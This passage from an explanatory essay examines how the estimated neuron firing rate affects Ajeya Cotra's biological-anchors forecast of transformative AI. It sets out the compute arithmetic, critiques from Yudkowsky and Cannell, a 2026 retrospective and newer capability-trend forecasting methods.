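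| Neural network, horizon of hours to years | 10³⁸ | 15% | about 60 times less |
| Genome: as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 10 times less |
| Evolution: all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | no change |

The last 10% of the weight goes to the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

The neural network anchors are so sensitive to the brain estimate because Cotra ties the number of parameters to the model's FLOP/s, and a model with fewer parameters needs less training data. The tenfold reduction in the brain estimate therefore cuts the model's FLOP/s tenfold and its training data by nearly as much. The genome anchor fixes the parameters at 750 million, so the reduction lowers only the FLOP/s.

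For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time over 10¹⁶ seconds, each with about as much computing power as a nematode worm (10⁴ FLOP/s). This calculation doesn't use an estimate of the human brain's computing power.

Cotra's median date for affordable training was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved her personal median from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. She had come to think that automating AI research alone would be transformative, and that training with short horizons might be enough for that. She had also underestimated by nearly ten times how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. One finding favored a later date. The "Chinchilla" study of language models had found that data should grow in proportion to parameters, faster than the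 power of 0.8 in her formula. None of these reasons was new evidence about the brain.

### From a firing rate to a date

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to trace from the firing rate. The table uses Lennie's 3.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 10 FLOP per arriving spike, the middle of Carlsmith's range of 1 to 100.

| Step | At 0.16 Hz | At 1.2 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes through synapses per second | 5 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
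| Brain FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| FLOP in 10⁹ seconds of life | 5 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Training FLOP, at 1,000 times a lifetime | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁷ |

Cotra's own round figures fall in between, at 10²⁴ FLOP for a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s over 10⁹ seconds. A brain estimate ten times lower gives 10²³ FLOP. A commenter on her 2022 update used that lower figure and pointed out that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

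To turn a change in training FLOP into a change of date, one needs the growth of effective compute, which is the computation that developers can afford multiplied by the gains from better algorithms:

shift in years = log₁₀(change in training FLOP) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth of effective compute)

If effective compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold change in training FLOP takes 1 ÷ 0.70, or 1.4 years, to make up.

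| Yearly growth of effective compute | Shift for a 10-fold change in training FLOP | Shift for a 60-fold change |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times | 1.8 years | 3.2 years |
| 5 times | 1.4 years | 2.5 years |
| 10.7 times | 1.0 year | 1.7 years |

The firing rate enters Cotra's reasoning twice, through the brain's FLOP/s and through the number of parameters. She gets the number of parameters by dividing the model's FLOP/s by about 30, a divisor that depends on how often a model would use each parameter. As evidence she cites Carlsmith's figure of 0.1 to 2 spikes per synapse per second, along with the speed of speech and human reaction times. If neurons fire ten times more slowly, then on this analogy a model also uses each parameter ten times less often. The number of parameters stays close to the number of synapses, and training FLOP falls tenfold. The 60-fold column would apply if she put the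 lower brain estimate into her formula and changed nothing else, and her main anchors could then move by more than 1.4 years.

Other parts of the forecast further reduce the effect of the error. Some methods of estimating the brain's computing power don't use a firing rate, such as counting a calculation for every synapse at each step of a simulation, or scaling up from artificial vision systems. If a forecaster gives these methods half the weight and averages the powers of ten, a tenfold error in the firing rate shifts the brain estimate by only half a power of ten, or 0.7 years at fivefold annual growth. The error doesn't change the evolution anchor. Cotra also ruled out amounts of computation that companies had already used by 2020, and gave less probability to amounts somewhat above them, reasoning that someone would otherwise have already built transformative AI. This limits how much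 earlier a very low firing rate can make the forecast date.

Estimates of the human rate differ by less than tenfold. Going from 0.16 to 1.2 Hz moves the lifetime anchor's date back by 1.25 years if compute grows fivefold a year. Even if the human cortex fired at 5 Hz, like the rat's auditory cortex, the date would be only 2.1 years later than at 0.16 Hz. By comparison, going from Cotra's shortest horizon to her longest multiplies training FLOP by ten million, which moves the date by ten years.

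### Is the brain a guide to what AI needs?

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the whole approach in an essay on "biology-inspired" timelines. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much an AI system needs from how much a brain uses. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI to appear once computers could draw 20 watts.

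He also expected researchers to find new methods that a smooth trend in algorithmic progress can't represent. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, summarises this as the argument that either deep learning would succeed well before the 2050s or people would invent something better in the meantime. Even a perfect measurement of every neuron in the cortex would not affect either of Yudkowsky's arguments.

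In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had called Cotra's forecast the one he found most informative. He replied to Yudkowsky that he used it to bound the date, not to pinpoint it. Cotra's weights suit that reading, since she gave about 80% probability to the view that the amount of computation in the long-horizon neural network anchor, or less, would be enough. Carlsmith likewise remarks that it is easier to show that some amount of computation is enough than to show that it is necessary.

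This defence is reasonable, but an upper bound doesn't tell anyone how much earlier AI might arrive, which is much of what people wanted from the forecast. It also makes underestimating the firing rate more serious than overestimating it, because an underestimate could make the bound wrong, while an overestimate only makes it looser than necessary. The awake rodent recordings of 5 to 7 Hz are therefore a bigger worry for Karnofsky's use of the anchors than a large population of silent neurons would be.

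Knowing the exact firing rate would not settle disputes about data and evolution either. A commenter on Cotra's update observed that an animal can double its experience only by living twice as long or by doubling what its neurons take in. Evolution may therefore have favoured large brains that learn from little data, whereas an AI developer with plenty of text can train a smaller model for longer. A second commenter replied that the total computation matters more than how it is divided between model size and training time, and that a larger model still learns new things faster. Others pointed out that the lifetime anchor leaves out what evolution has already built into a newborn's brain.

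Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, has defended brain-based estimates by arguing that the brain is close to the practical limits of energy-efficient computation, so an AI with similar abilities will need similar resources. In his view, the missing ingredient is knowledge of the right algorithms. In 2022 he thought that about 1,000 graphics processors could already run some 1,000 copies of a brain-sized model, all sharing the same parameters.

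His critics reply that a brain can use energy efficiently without using operations efficiently. Neurons are so slow that evolution could never have used an image-processing method with 1,000 steps in sequence, but a chip can run one easily. Energy is also cheap for AI developers, so they can waste far more of it than an animal can.

The metabolic evidence supports part of Cannell's case. Lennie's upper limit on the average firing rate implies that neurons are under strong pressure to limit their spikes, so the brain probably uses each spike efficiently. But the evidence doesn't show that a machine without the same energy constraint would need an equivalent operation for each one.

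### Biological anchors after six years

Alexander's retrospective traces most of the error in Cotra's date to algorithms. Effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, while her forecast implied 3.6-fold. She was close on spending and hardware prices. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they became about 200% more efficient. She had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers and had said she spent less time on this part than on any other.

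Her middle anchors were about twelve powers of ten above the training runs of 2020. Growth of 3.6 times a year would close that gap in 22 years, and growth of 10.7 times a year would close it in 12. In 2023 Tom Davidson published an updated version of her model, and in 2025 John Crox reran it with measured growth rates and got a date of 2030. Alexander counts that date in the method's favour because it agrees with current opinion, though agreement with an actual arrival date would be stronger support. He also reports that dropping every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

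Actual training runs are still far below most of the anchors. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discloses that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. These include models that set new performance records, according to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says the figure covers both the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the reinforcement learning that follows, in which it is trained by reward. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

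A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses 100 times the computation of a human lifetime on Cotra's figures, and 100,000 times less than her short-horizon anchor. But her anchors assume 2020 algorithms. With six years of threefold yearly improvement, 10²⁶ FLOP is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is above the lifetime anchor, but about 140 times below the short-horizon anchor and 400,000 times below the medium-horizon one. If the brain's FLOP/s were ten times lower and her formula otherwise unchanged, the short-horizon anchor would fall to about 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, only twice the adjusted figure for these runs.

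The conversion is rough. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so no single yearly factor applies at every scale. Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between the first stage of training and ability. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

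Leading forecasts now mostly start from what AI systems can do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. Forecasters extend that trend and combine it with estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research that AI performs. Other forecasters follow indexes that combine many benchmarks, such as Epoch AI's. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist found that the rate of progress on that index roughly doubled for OpenAI in 2024 and for Anthropic in late 2025, and suggested that the same advance in reinforcement learning had reached the two companies at different times.

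These methods don't need the brain's FLOP/s, but their results can depend even more heavily on a single number. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a 2026 analysis, starts with tasks of 87 hours and assumes that this length doubles every month. After seven months it would be 11,136 hours, more than five years of full-time work, compared with about 290 hours if the doubling time were four months. In the analysis, entering the one-month figure into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts research automation, produced a date of January 2027 for an AI that can automate all AI research.

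Forecasters also have to decide how long a task must be before an AI that can do it counts as transformative. The model's developers guessed that AI would seriously speed up its own development once it could handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months. Cotra faced a similar question when she chose her horizons, and a more accurate firing rate wouldn't have helped her answer it.
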